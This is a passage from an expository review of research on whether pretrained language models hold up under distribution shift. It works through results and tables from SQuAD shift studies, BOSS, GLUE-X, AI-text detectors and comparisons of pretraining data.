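Miller and colleagues asked whether the new sets contain more of the difficult kinds of question. They measured each model's F1 on each type of answer in SQuAD, such as names, numbers and places, and recalculated its score using the mix of types in the new set. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of two or three points, much less than the actual loss. A similar calculation, based on how much the sentence structure of the question differs from that of the answer, predicted a loss of 1.9 points. Differences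 in the reasoning required, hand-labelled for a sample of 192 questions per set, explained almost none of the drop. None of these measures explains why the change of source lowers the models' scores.

### The trend line

The size of the drop is easy to predict, though hard to explain. For each new test set, Miller and colleagues plotted every model's score on that set against its SQuAD score and fitted a line.

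| New test set | Slope | R² | Slope, probit scale | R², probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, so even on Amazon the SQuAD score accounts for about nine tenths of it. The slope is the number of points that a model gains on the new set, on average, for each point gained on SQuAD. If *x* is the SQuAD score and *y* = *a* + *bx* is the line, the drop is

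$$x - y = (1-b)x - a$$

The slope on Amazon is 1.36, so the drop shrinks by 0.36 points for each extra point on SQuAD. On the *New York Times*, the slope is close to 1, so the drop stays about the same as models become more accurate.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that gains in accuracy do not directly reduce the drop. The *New York Times* results are consistent with this claim, but on Reddit and Amazon, more accurate models generally have smaller drops. A small drop for BERT on Amazon reviews is therefore at least partly what we should expect from its SQuAD score.

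The last two columns of the table use a different scale. Scores cannot go above 100, so a model at 90 has less room to improve than one at 50, and five points mean more at the top. The probit scale allows for this by replacing each score, written as a fraction, with its value under the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, Φ. The fitted relation becomes

$$\Phi^{-1}(y) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(x)$$

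On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 is almost three times as large as a rise from 50 to 55. Using it noticeably improves the fit for Reddit and Amazon, where scores vary most, and changes how much is left for pretraining to explain.

Miller and colleagues also tested the same models on SQuAD passages to which an attacker had added a misleading sentence, chosen from up to five candidates as the one that hurt each model most. SQuAD scores predicted these results less well than under natural shift, with an R² of 0.73 on the ordinary scale and 0.82 on the probit scale. The close fit seems to be partly a feature of natural shift.

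### Working through the Amazon results

The table below gives F1 scores for four of the models and the average for the three human annotators. BiDAF and BiDAF with self-attention, which lets the network compare distant parts of a passage, have no pretrained encoder. The next model adds ELMo, the pretrained LSTM language model, to BiDAF with self-attention.

| Model | SQuAD | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
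|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention | 81.0 | 77.5 | 65.8 | 61.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

From BiDAF to the ELMo model, the SQuAD score rises by 8.7 points and the Amazon score by 13.0. A straight line through those two models, extended to BERT-Large's SQuAD score, predicts 79.4 on Amazon. BERT-Large scored 80.8, so the prediction was only 1.4 points too low, even though BERT-Large's Amazon score is 24.6 points above BiDAF's.

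This is only an illustration, because a line fits any two points exactly and a different pair would give a different prediction. One of these models also contains a pretrained component, ELMo. If ELMo made its model more robust, the line would already include that effect, so it would not appear as a deviation from the line when we reach BERT.

The fit to all the models is a better check. Averaging the published scores gives about 84.3 on SQuAD and 66.9 on Amazon, and a fitted line always passes through the averages. With the published slope of 1.36, the prediction for BERT-Large is

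$$66.9 + 1.36 \times (92.7 - 84.3) \approx 78.3$$

so BERT-Large is 2.5 points above the line. On the probit scale, which fits the data better, the same calculation gives about 80.0, and BERT-Large is less than a point above it. The confidence interval for its Amazon score runs from 80.2 to 81.5, so it does seem to beat even the probit prediction, but by a small amount compared with its lead over BiDAF.

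The two models with self-attention give a cleaner comparison because, judging by their names, they differ only in ELMo. Adding ELMo raised the SQuAD score by 4.9 points. Multiplying this gain by the slope for each new set gives the gain we should expect there from that improvement alone.

| New test set | Gain expected from the line | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Reddit | 5.8 | 6.8 |
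| Amazon | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The line accounts for more than 80% of the gain on every set. The remaining gain always favours pretraining and is largest on Amazon, where scores also drop most. We would see this pattern if pretraining added a little robustness of its own. It could also come from the straight line being a poor fit, since the unexplained gain on Amazon is a little smaller on the probit scale.

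One reason this analysis may understate the benefit of pretraining is that the 107 models include the pretrained ones, which pull the fitted line towards themselves. Of the 23 models with the highest SQuAD scores, 17 have BERT or XLNet in their names. A line fitted only to from-scratch models would be a stricter test, but it would have to be extrapolated several points beyond the best of them to reach BERT-Large.

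Individual models scatter widely around the line relating shifted scores to standard scores. Three of the entries scored 86.7 on SQuAD. On Amazon, one based on BERT scored 71.8, and the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, a network published a few months before BERT, scored 66.6. This 5-point gap is weak evidence of a benefit from pretraining, because the third entry, an ensemble called DNET for which Miller and colleagues cite no paper, scored 72.0. With this much scatter, it is hard to tell from a few models whether pretraining gives an advantage of two or three points.

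Miller and colleagues also tested five systems from the MRQA competition, which were trained on six question-answering datasets instead of SQuAD alone. Apple's entry, Delphi, was far above the line. It scored 94.7 on SQuAD, 87.7 on Amazon and 88.0 on Reddit, compared with 94.9, 85.7 and 84.9 for an XLNet variant from the SQuAD ranking. Many of the MRQA systems showed little or no improvement over the line, so varied training data does not help every model. Delphi was more than 4 points below the human score on both Amazon and Reddit.

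### Hundreds of pretrained models

The results from Miller and colleagues do not show whether pretrained models differ in robustness. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) examined this question with more than 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They used SQuAD as the standard test and 15 datasets as shifted tests, consisting of the four from Miller and colleagues and eleven from the MRQA collection.

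Their measure is effective robustness, the amount by which a model's shifted score exceeds what the trend line predicts from its standard score:

$$\text{effective robustness} = y - \beta(x)$$

Here *x* is the F1 score on SQuAD, *y* is the average F1 on the other sets, and β is the line fitted to fully fine-tuned models. By this kind of measure, BERT-Large's effective robustness on the Amazon reviews is 2.5 points with the straight line and 0.8 with the probit one.

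The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns, and covered the three main kinds of transformer: encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once; decoders such as GPT-2, which predict a text one word at a time; and models with both parts, such as T5. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned them in the standard way, by adding a layer that marks the start and end of the answer, all three kinds were equally robust. Models with higher SQuAD scores did better on the other datasets by a predictable amount.

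To isolate the effect of size, they compared versions of BERT with one another and versions of GPT-2 with one another, since the models in each family share a design and a pretraining collection. They found no strong correlation between effective robustness and the number of parameters. Larger models may still do better on unfamiliar text, but where they do, the improvement is about what we would expect from their SQuAD scores.

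Awadalla and colleagues found that two methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, did not move models noticeably above the line either. Both train a model on slightly perturbed inputs or internal representations so that small changes affect it less. The researchers suggest that earlier work may have found benefits because it didn't test question answering. They also tried methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's weights, such as adapters and LoRA. The resulting models were about as robust as fully fine-tuned ones, even though these methods might be expected to preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining.

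The main exceptions were models that answered from a prompt, with few or no training examples, which lay above the line.

Results varied somewhat across the 15 datasets behind the average. On the new Wikipedia set, scores barely dropped. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions with passages from a web search, the line was flatter, so gains on SQuAD came with smaller gains there. On DROP, which asks about quantities, fine-tuned models improved much faster once they had passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. The standard score is a useful guide on most of these datasets, but its relation to the shifted score has to be measured separately for each one.

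For the dispute over pretraining, the more serious limitation is that the collection contains no from-scratch models. Because the line was fitted to fine-tuned pretrained models, their average effective robustness is close to zero by construction. If pretraining gave every model the same 3-point advantage on unfamiliar text, the whole line would sit 3 points higher, and we could not detect the advantage from these results. Awadalla and colleagues show that the choice among pretrained models makes little difference to shifted scores once we know their SQuAD scores. The evidence that pretrained and from-scratch models roughly share a line comes from Miller and colleagues.

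The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with the comparison of architectures. The three kinds of transformer were pretrained on different data, which could in principle have cancelled out a difference in design. The researchers also trained only on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and included one training run per fine-tuned model. As a check, they trained RoBERTa Large several times with different starting weights and data orders, and found that its robustness did not differ substantially on average.

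### Does the line matter to someone using the model?

Defenders of the claim that pretraining makes models robust can accept most of this and reply that it changes little in practice. A company that wants to answer questions about product reviews cares how many answers will be right. BERT-Large scored 80.8 on the Amazon set and lost 11.9 points, while BiDAF scored 56.2 and lost 21.0. BERT-Large is better by both measures, and its position relative to a line fitted to a hundred other models doesn't change how many questions it answers correctly.

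This reply seems right for choosing between those two models. Pretraining was also how most models reached the top of the SQuAD ranking. Even if any method that raised BiDAF's score to 92.7 would have worked as well on the Amazon reviews, developers needed such a method, and pretraining was one.

The two views lead to different decisions when standard scores are close. If pretraining itself adds robustness, a developer should prefer a pretrained model to a from-scratch model with the same standard score. If shifted scores simply follow standard scores, the developer has no reason to prefer either, and could choose among candidates on the standard test alone, without labeling the new text.

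That last step is risky even where the line fits well. The slope and position of the line depend on the source, so a developer moving to a source that nobody has measured can guess which model will do best but not how far its score will fall. The predicted ranking can also be wrong. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score of all 107 models, 95.1, but scored 84.4 on the *New York Times* set, behind more than thirty other models. Its exact-match score fell from 89.9 to 50.9. Miller and colleagues standardised unusual characters and punctuation in the newspaper text to check whether they caused the drop, but it remained. Another version of XLNet scored 94.9 on SQuAD and 92.8 on the *New York Times* set.

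## The view that the early tests were too easy

The first two views rely largely on the same few test sets. Some researchers object that these sets are too easy, or too similar to the training data, to show how a model handles unfamiliar text. If so, the scores of RoBERTa and similar models dropped only slightly partly because the tests were easy, and they would drop further under harder shifts.

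Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this case most directly in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They surveyed earlier work and concluded that researchers had mostly chosen test sets by rule of thumb and popularity. Their main example is the pairing of SST with IMDb, which Hendrycks and colleagues had also used. Both contain film reviews, so the subject stays the same from one to the other. Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets, to replace such tests.

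### How BOSS chose its datasets

BOSS covers sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, reading comprehension and named entity recognition. Each task has one training dataset and three shifted test sets. Yuan and colleagues wanted the training dataset to be large and varied, so that a model could learn the task properly. They took at most one test set from each source of text and preferred sets unlike the training data. Among the remaining candidates, they favoured those on which a trained model lost the most accuracy.

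To measure similarity, they used SimCSE, a version of RoBERTa that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They averaged these lists over each dataset and compared the averages:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = 100 \times \frac{\bar a \cdot \bar b}{\lVert \bar a \rVert \, \lVert \bar b \rVert}$$

Here *ā* and *b̄* are the averages for datasets *A* and *B*, and a score of 100 means they point in the same direction. SST and IMDb score 84.6, the third-highest among the 21 pairs of sentiment datasets.

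For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large, a pretrained transformer with about 740 million parameters, on Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product and tested it on all seven candidate datasets.

| Test set | Labels | Average length, words | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC, product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86.0 | 95.6 |
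| DynaSent, difficult sentences | 3 | 14 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp, customer reviews | 3 | 132 | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 2 | 229 | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval, tweets | 3 | 20 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

BOSS includes the sentiment datasets DynaSent, SemEval and SST. A model that labels nine in ten Amazon reviews correctly does only moderately better on SemEval's tweets than the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels. It would have seemed robust if tested only on IMDb and Yelp.

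### What made the chosen sets hard

The table supports the claim that some popular tests are easy, but not the explanation that their similarity to Amazon makes them easy. IMDb and SST are about equally far from Amazon by the SimCSE measure, yet the model scores 17.5 points higher on IMDb. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, yet the model scores 42 points lower on DynaSent.

The other tasks have similar exceptions. For a model trained on SQuAD, the candidate most similar to the training passages is AdvQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat reading-comprehension models, and the model scores 51.2 F1 on it. The least similar candidate is a pool of four test sets that Miller and colleagues built. The model scores 89.0 there, its highest score on any shifted test set. Yuan and colleagues left this pool out of BOSS because it was the least challenging.

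Text length predicts accuracy on the sentiment sets better than similarity does. The model scores at least 89% on every set whose texts average more than 50 words, and at most 75% on the three sets of short texts. A long review usually contains several clues to its writer's opinion, while a tweet may contain one or none.

The labels differ too. IMDb and DSC have no neutral category, which makes them easier. On Amazon and Yelp, neutral reviews are those with three stars, and they often mix praise with complaints. For SST, Yuan and colleagues counted the middle fifth of a sentiment scale from 0 to 1 as neutral. A neutral tweet may express no opinion. A model could therefore learn Amazon's labels perfectly and still disagree with the people who labelled the tweets.

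A native model, trained and tested on tweets, would show how much of the 41-point drop comes from harder text. Yuan and colleagues report no such scores for SemEval or DynaSent, so we can't calculate the target drop.

Favouring large losses also raises the average drop. The table below gives the average score, calculated from the published results, for the sets that entered BOSS and for the candidates that did not.

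| Task and training data | In-distribution | Sets in BOSS | Sets left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Amazon | 90.9 | 57.5 | 92.5 |
| Toxic comments, Civil Comments | 87.2 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| Inference, MNLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 76.0 |
| Reading comprehension, SQuAD (F1) | 93.1 | 50.8 | 75.2 |

Yuan and colleagues left out some of these sets for other reasons, such as similarity to the training data. Even so, a benchmark built this way measures how badly a pretrained model can fail rather than how badly it usually does. Hard tests make sense for a benchmark meant to stay useful as models improve. But its averages cannot show that the milder results of 2020 were unrepresentative, because a developer's new text might be more like Yelp than like DynaSent.

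Four of the fifteen shifted sets also fall partly or wholly outside natural distribution shift. People wrote all of AdvQA and ANLI (an inference set) and part of DynaSent to mislead a model. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to online comments. GPT-3, an early large language model, generated the text of two more sets, ToxiGen and WANLI.

Without those six, large drops remain. The models lose 41 points on tweets, 23 on a set of hateful tweets that includes indirect insults, and 29 on questions about CNN articles. On ContractNLI, where the premise is a whole legal contract of about 1,700 words, accuracy falls from 89.4% to 37.1%. MNLI's premises average 20 words, so few developers would expect that transfer to work. The drop on CNN articles is harder to dismiss because news is ordinary prose and the task is still to mark an answer in a passage.

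### Three relations between standard and shifted scores

BOSS also provides evidence about the trend line. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of weights that training could change. They plotted each resulting model's score on shifted data against its in-distribution score and found three patterns.

The most common pattern, seen for sentiment, names and two of the three toxic-comment sets, is a straight line between in-distribution and shifted scores. The slope is below 1, so an extra point in-distribution adds less than a point on the shifted set, and the drop grows as the model improves. Miller and colleagues found slopes above 1 on Reddit and Amazon.

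In reading comprehension, shifted scores rise slowly at first, then much faster once the SQuAD score passes a turning point. Awadalla and colleagues saw a similar pattern on DROP, the set of questions about quantities. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model first learns shortcuts that work only on the training data and later acquires more general knowledge of the task.

For inference, the relationship between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on ANLI is V-shaped. As MNLI accuracy rises from its lowest values, ANLI accuracy falls, and it recovers only after MNLI accuracy passes a turning point. Yuan and colleagues attribute the fall to a "distractor task", an easier task that a model can learn instead of the intended one. For example, a model might label a pair as entailment because the two sentences share many words. This shortcut often works on MNLI, so accuracy rises there, but it lowers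 accuracy on ANLI, whose examples were written to mislead models. Accuracy on ANLI can recover because a stronger model can learn to ignore the shortcut.

However, the V is a weak basis for a general rule. In the ANLI plot, it spans only about 28% to 38%, and guessing among three labels would score about 33%. Even T5-large reaches just 36.2%. The relation may look quite different among models that can do the task.

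Yuan and colleagues also removed outlying points by hand to make the fits clearer. They class their sentiment results as linear, although each plot contains two lines, a shallow one mainly for T5-small and a steeper one for the larger models. The AdvCivil pair fits none of the patterns, since models that do better on ordinary comments do worse on the altered ones. This is a further sign that adversarial edits and natural shifts behave differently.

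Five methods meant to improve robustness did little to close the gaps. The most useful, FreeLB, raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6% but changed most other scores on shifted data by less than 4 points. It also made little difference in the question-answering tests by Awadalla and colleagues. Large language models that answered from a prompt did better than fine-tuned models on most of the shifted sets.

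### GLUE-X and the human comparison

BOSS deliberately selects hard shifts. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from a year earlier, did not require hard shifts and still found large drops. It kept the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks, and added 13 test sets from other sources with the same kinds of label. It then fine-tuned about 20 pretrained models, from DistilBERT to T5-large.

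Every model did worse on the new sets, with scores falling by an average of 20.05% relative to the original scores. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a drop of 14.6 points, or 16.3% of its original score. ELECTRA is a transformer pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced.

To set a human benchmark, annotators read instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 examples from each new set. They averaged 81.3, compared with 87.1 on the original tasks, a decline of 6.7%. No model matched them on the new sets.

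The human lead depends heavily on one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The new set for this task comes from English exams and includes items such as "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." ELECTRA-large scores 37.9 on it and humans score 59.0, a difference that accounts for about 40% of the gap between their averages. Scores on this task are correlations, so averaging them with accuracies gives only a rough summary. Without the grammar task, ELECTRA-large's decline is 12.5% instead of 16.3%.

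Humans beat the best model on five of the eight tasks, but Yang and colleagues mark the human scores on three of those five as provisional. The scores for the other two, grammar and inference, are firm.

The results below cover inference and the two paraphrase tasks. MRPC is a small set of sentence pairs, and QQP is a large set of paired questions from Quora. Each paraphrase model was tested on the other paraphrase set and on a set of tweets. The second score in each cell is the average over the model's new sets.

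| Model | Inference (MNLI) | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Paraphrase (QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 89.3 to 76.9 | 92.6 to 70.0 | 89.8 to 77.2 |
| T5-large | 88.8 to 76.4 | 92.0 to 72.7 | 90.6 to 72.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.5 to 77.3 | 92.4 to 65.2 | 90.4 to 76.1 |
| XLNet-large | 89.5 to 77.6 | 91.5 to 65.1 | 90.1 to 65.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.6 to 70.9 | 89.4 to 61.8 | 89.4 to 67.5 |
| T5-small | 82.8 to 70.7 | 89.1 to 71.6 | 89.1 to 67.2 |
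| Humans, new sets only | 84.1 | 84.7 (provisional) | 85.4 (provisional) |

On inference, every model loses about 12 points, regardless of size. Across the 19 models in the tables, the correlation between standard and shifted scores is about 0.98, and the slope is close to 1. The second view predicts this pattern.

The 12-point loss is an average over other genres of MNLI, SNLI's captions and SICK, which are very different sets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results suggest that SICK causes most of the loss, since their BERT lost 3.6 points from MNLI to SNLI and 29 from MNLI to SICK. If it lost nothing on the other MNLI genres, its average accuracy over the three sets would be about 73%, close to BERT-base's 70.9%. SICK seems to define contradiction differently from MNLI, so much of this "shift" may be a difference in labeling.

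The paraphrase results fit the second view less well. On QQP, all 19 models have standard scores within 2 points of one another, but their shifted scores range from 64.8 to 77.2. Standard scores alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer ELECTRA-large to XLNet-large, which scores 12 points lower on the new sets. On MRPC, T5-small has one of the lowest standard scores and the second-highest shifted score.

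Yang and colleagues say that standard and shifted scores on MRPC are inversely correlated, but in their tables the correlation is positive, at about 0.6. On QQP it is about 0.7. The standard scores are also so close together that small differences between training runs could hide a stronger relation.

Part of the drop on paraphrase may come from the metric. Yang and colleagues average accuracy and F1 for these tasks, and F1 changes with the share of true paraphrases in the test set. Desai and Durrett, who used accuracy alone, found a far smaller drop for BERT when it moved from Quora questions to tweets.

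Accuracy fell far less on sentiment classification. ELECTRA-large dropped from 97.3% on SST-2 to an average of 94.7% on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart, still above the human score of 92.4%. This supports Yuan and colleagues' complaint about the older sentiment tests, at least for two-label reviews.

### Which old tests are still hard

By 2023, a larger set of experiments could show how many of the usual tests were too easy for current models. For *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, researchers collected training and test pairs from 177 papers published from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and averaged each score over three training runs.

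On 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted set. In most cases, even a small model met both criteria. The researchers recommend against using these pairs for further work on robustness.

Many other pairs remained hard, including almost all of those for paraphrase and for checking claims against evidence. No reading-comprehension model both scored above 90 F1 and kept a similar score on shifted text. Among models with at least 85 F1 on their own test set, the best score on NewsQA was 66.6, which was 24.9 points below that model's in-distribution score. In BOSS, the SQuAD model had a similar score of 63.8 on the same news questions.

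The lowest scores in the study, below 44%, all came from test sets that researchers designed to be difficult. The researchers warn that such sets may not reflect ordinary changes of genre. This is a reason to treat ANLI and NewsQA as evidence about different things, although BOSS classes both as distribution shift.

### Easy for which models?

A test can be easy for pretrained models because of their pretraining. In the 2020 tests, for example, RoBERTa's performance fell only a little between IMDb and SST-2, while the word2vec LSTM's fell substantially. Dropping film reviews from a benchmark because a pretrained model handles them well also removes a case in which pretraining seems to have helped.

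The similarity measure has the same problem. SimCSE is a pretrained transformer, so a score of 84.6 means that critics' sentences and viewers' reviews have similar representations in a model of that kind. Their representations may be less similar in a network that learns everything except its word vectors from one of the two sets.

BOSS and GLUE-X both show that pretrained models can degrade sharply, but neither includes from-scratch models, so they cannot show whether pretraining still gives an advantage on the harder test sets. An LSTM's performance might drop as much on SemEval tweets as T5-large's, or far more.

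In *BloomNet*, Waheed, Goyal and colleagues (2021) ran a small comparison on a shift where pretrained models do lose a lot of performance. They trained classifiers to sort exam questions into six levels of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. The training collection had 600 questions, and the shifted set had 141 from other websites and publications.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop |
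|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58.5 | 47.1 | 11.4 |
| ConvNet | 60.7 | 49.8 | 10.9 |
| Weighted word counts with a random forest | 70.7 | 62.1 | 8.5 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 80.5 | 67.8 | 12.7 |
| RoBERTa | 82.0 | 68.7 | 13.4 |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, beats both from-scratch networks, probably because 600 questions are too few to train a network from random weights. RoBERTa has the largest drop in the table but is still the most accurate on the unfamiliar questions. Its lead over the word-count model shrinks from 11.3 points on familiar questions to 6.5 on unfamiliar ones. It makes 39% fewer errors than that model on familiar questions and 17% fewer on unfamiliar ones.

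This fits the third view, on which the advantage should survive a hard shift but get smaller. The evidence is thin, though. With 141 test questions, the sampling error on RoBERTa's shifted score is about 4 points. Both collections are small, and Waheed and colleagues expect results to change on larger ones.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Detecting AI-written text is a current application in which classifiers fail sharply under distribution shift. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of four collections and tested it on all four. IntelLabs consists of peer reviews, MAGE covers ten kinds of text, FAID contains academic writing, and MIRAGE mixes five subject areas. The paper used these collections because other teams had released them for testing detectors, not because they were difficult.

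The table gives the percentage of AI-written texts that each detector catches when its threshold lets it wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

Random scores would catch 1%, so a detector that is nearly perfect on peer reviews is almost useless on MAGE. The MIRAGE detector does better on peer reviews than on its own test set, but it catches only 4.2% of FAID's AI-written texts.

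Both the subject and the AI system that wrote the text can change between collections, and FAID tests these changes separately. RoBERTa labelled each text as human, AI or a mixture, with 93.7% accuracy on familiar material. It scored 92.7% on academic text from unfamiliar AI systems, 72.7% on English-language exam essays written by people or familiar systems, and 67.7% with both changes together. Most of the loss therefore came from the new kind of writing. Further training on a small labelled set of such essays raised accuracy on them to 91.5%, so the task itself was not much harder there.

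Testing on a new kind of text within MAGE lowered the detector's performance less than testing on another collection. When the researchers trained on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested on the tenth, the detector caught 58.8% of AI-written texts on average, compared with 80.1% in the standard test. The share ranged from 27.4% to 86.6%, depending on which kind they held out.

In these held-out tests, the detector also gave 60.4% of human-written texts a probability of at least 95% of being AI-written. Average AUROC was still high, at 0.934, because it measures only whether AI-written texts tend to score higher than human-written ones, not how many human-written texts a fixed threshold would flag.

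In one transfer that largely worked, the detector trained on MAGE caught 89.6% of the ChatGPT answers in HC3, an early collection covering finance, medicine, Reddit questions and other topics. MAGE's variety may have helped, although the same detector failed on FAID. Early ChatGPT answers may also be easier to recognise.

The study did not include a from-scratch detector, so it cannot show whether a word-count model would have done better or worse. In the 2026 audit of fake-news detection, a linear model beat the pretrained transformer on unfamiliar topics, which suggests that an ordinary change of topic can eliminate the advantage of pretraining.

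## How much of the gain comes from the pretraining data

The advantage of pretraining varies widely from one shift to another. The simplest explanation for this advantage is that a larger and more varied pretraining collection leaves fewer kinds of writing new to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues drew this conclusion mainly from comparing RoBERTa with BERT Large.

### BERT and RoBERTa

The two networks are about the same size, and RoBERTa's performance dropped less on most of the shifts in the 2020 tables. The three examples below show accuracy in the first row and correlation in the other two.

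| Trained on, then tested on | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, then IMDb | 93.6 to 88.3 | 95.6 to 92.8 |
| MSRvid, then Images | 93.9 to 86.8 | 94.9 to 90.4 |
| MSRpar, then Headlines | 81.6 to 71.7 | 86.8 to 83.9 |

BERT was pretrained on 13 GB of plain text and RoBERTa on 160 GB, according to *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022). BERT's text was 76% Wikipedia and 24% books, while RoBERTa's was 90% web pages, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023).

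Besides changing the pretraining text, RoBERTa's developers trained the model for longer and in larger batches, hid a new selection of words each time it returned to a passage, and dropped BERT's second task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. Any of these changes could improve the model, so comparing RoBERTa with BERT can't isolate the effect of the text.

It is also unclear how much of RoBERTa's lead is robustness and how much is general accuracy. When the shift is from SST-2 to IMDb, RoBERTa makes 31% fewer errors than BERT Large on SST-2 and 38% fewer on IMDb. When the shift is from IMDb to SST-2, it makes 20% fewer errors on IMDb and 21% fewer on SST-2, which is about what we would expect if it made a fifth fewer errors on all text.

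XLNet was pretrained on 158 GB of text, nearly the same amount as RoBERTa, and about 90% of each collection came from the web. In the GLUE-X tests, XLNet-large matched RoBERTa-large on the standard Quora paraphrase set but scored about 11 points lower on the new paraphrase sets. A similar amount and mix of pretraining text therefore does not guarantee similar results on shifted text.

### Why GloVe's 840 billion tokens were not enough

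The GloVe models are the main evidence that the amount of pretraining data alone does not explain the gain. Their vectors were trained on about 280 times as much text as BERT, yet the ConvNet with GloVe vectors lost an average of about 33 points of correlation on the four similarity shifts, compared with 8 for BERT Base.

The from-scratch models allow a narrower comparison of the same network with two sets of word vectors. The standard word2vec vectors were trained on 100 billion words, about an eighth of GloVe's total. If Hendrycks and colleagues used those vectors, GloVe's extra text did not help the ConvNet, which lost about 33 points with either set. It did seem to help the LSTM, which lost an average of 46 points with word2vec and 37 with GloVe. Even with GloVe, the LSTM lost more than four times as many points as BERT Base.

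The likely reason is that GloVe fits its word vectors to counts of how often words occur near one another, which limits what the vectors can store. More text makes the counts more reliable, but each word still gets one fixed vector, so "masterpiece" has the same vector in "a masterpiece" and in "hardly a masterpiece". The vectors don't record how "hardly" affects the words after it, so the network above them has to learn that from labelled examples. If those examples are short sentences by critics, the network learns the constructions that critics use.

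To predict the hidden word in "the film was so dull that I nearly fell ___", an encoder has to combine information from several of the other words. Pretraining adjusts the layers that do this after each wrong prediction, so they have already been trained on many kinds of sentence when the labelled task begins. This may be why Howard and Ruder's pretrained LSTM needed so few labels, although they showed this on test text similar to the training text.

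This argument shows that a huge amount of text can't make up for a missing encoder, but not whether an encoder benefits from more text or more varied text. To find out, researchers need to change the text and hold the model fixed.

### Pretraining on the task's own text

Krishna and colleagues removed outside text from pretraining altogether. In what they call self-pretraining, they started a small ELECTRA model (14 million parameters) from random weights, pretrained it on the unlabelled text of a task's own training set, and then fine-tuned it on the same examples with their labels. They did this for ten datasets, ranging from 27 MB to 1.4 GB, and compared the results with the standard ELECTRA, pretrained on the Wikipedia and book text used for BERT.

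A control model was also pretrained on a random sample of Wikipedia the same size as the task's training set. The table gives accuracy on each dataset's own test set.

| Dataset | No pretraining | Wikipedia sample of equal size | Own training text | Wikipedia and books, 13 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (27 MB) | 91.8 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Quora paraphrase (43 MB) | 82.9 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
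| MNLI inference (65 MB) | 65.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Amazon sentiment (1.4 GB) | 93.9 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.1 |

Self-pretraining beat the standard model on seven of the ten datasets. Even on MNLI, where it fell short, 65 MB of either kind of text gave more than three quarters of the gain from a collection 200 times larger. Results were similar for a RoBERTa model with 110 million parameters, which did better with self-pretraining on five datasets. Most of the in-distribution gain from pretraining therefore seems to come from predicting hidden or replaced words, which needs little text.

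Reading comprehension depended more on outside text. On SQuAD, the ELECTRA model reached an F1 of 15.8 without pretraining, 63.0 with self-pretraining and 76.0 with the standard pretraining corpus. SQuAD also had the least text for self-pretraining of any task discussed so far, at 19 MB.

All of these scores are in-distribution. Krishna and colleagues describe one experiment as out-of-distribution, but after pretraining on one dataset's text, they fine-tuned the model on labelled examples from the dataset they tested it on. Nobody tested a self-pretrained classifier on a new source without further training. That test would separate the explanations. If varied outside text makes pretrained models robust, a self-pretrained model should match the standard one on familiar text, but its score should fall further on unfamiliar text. If shifted scores simply follow standard scores, the two models'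 scores should fall about equally.

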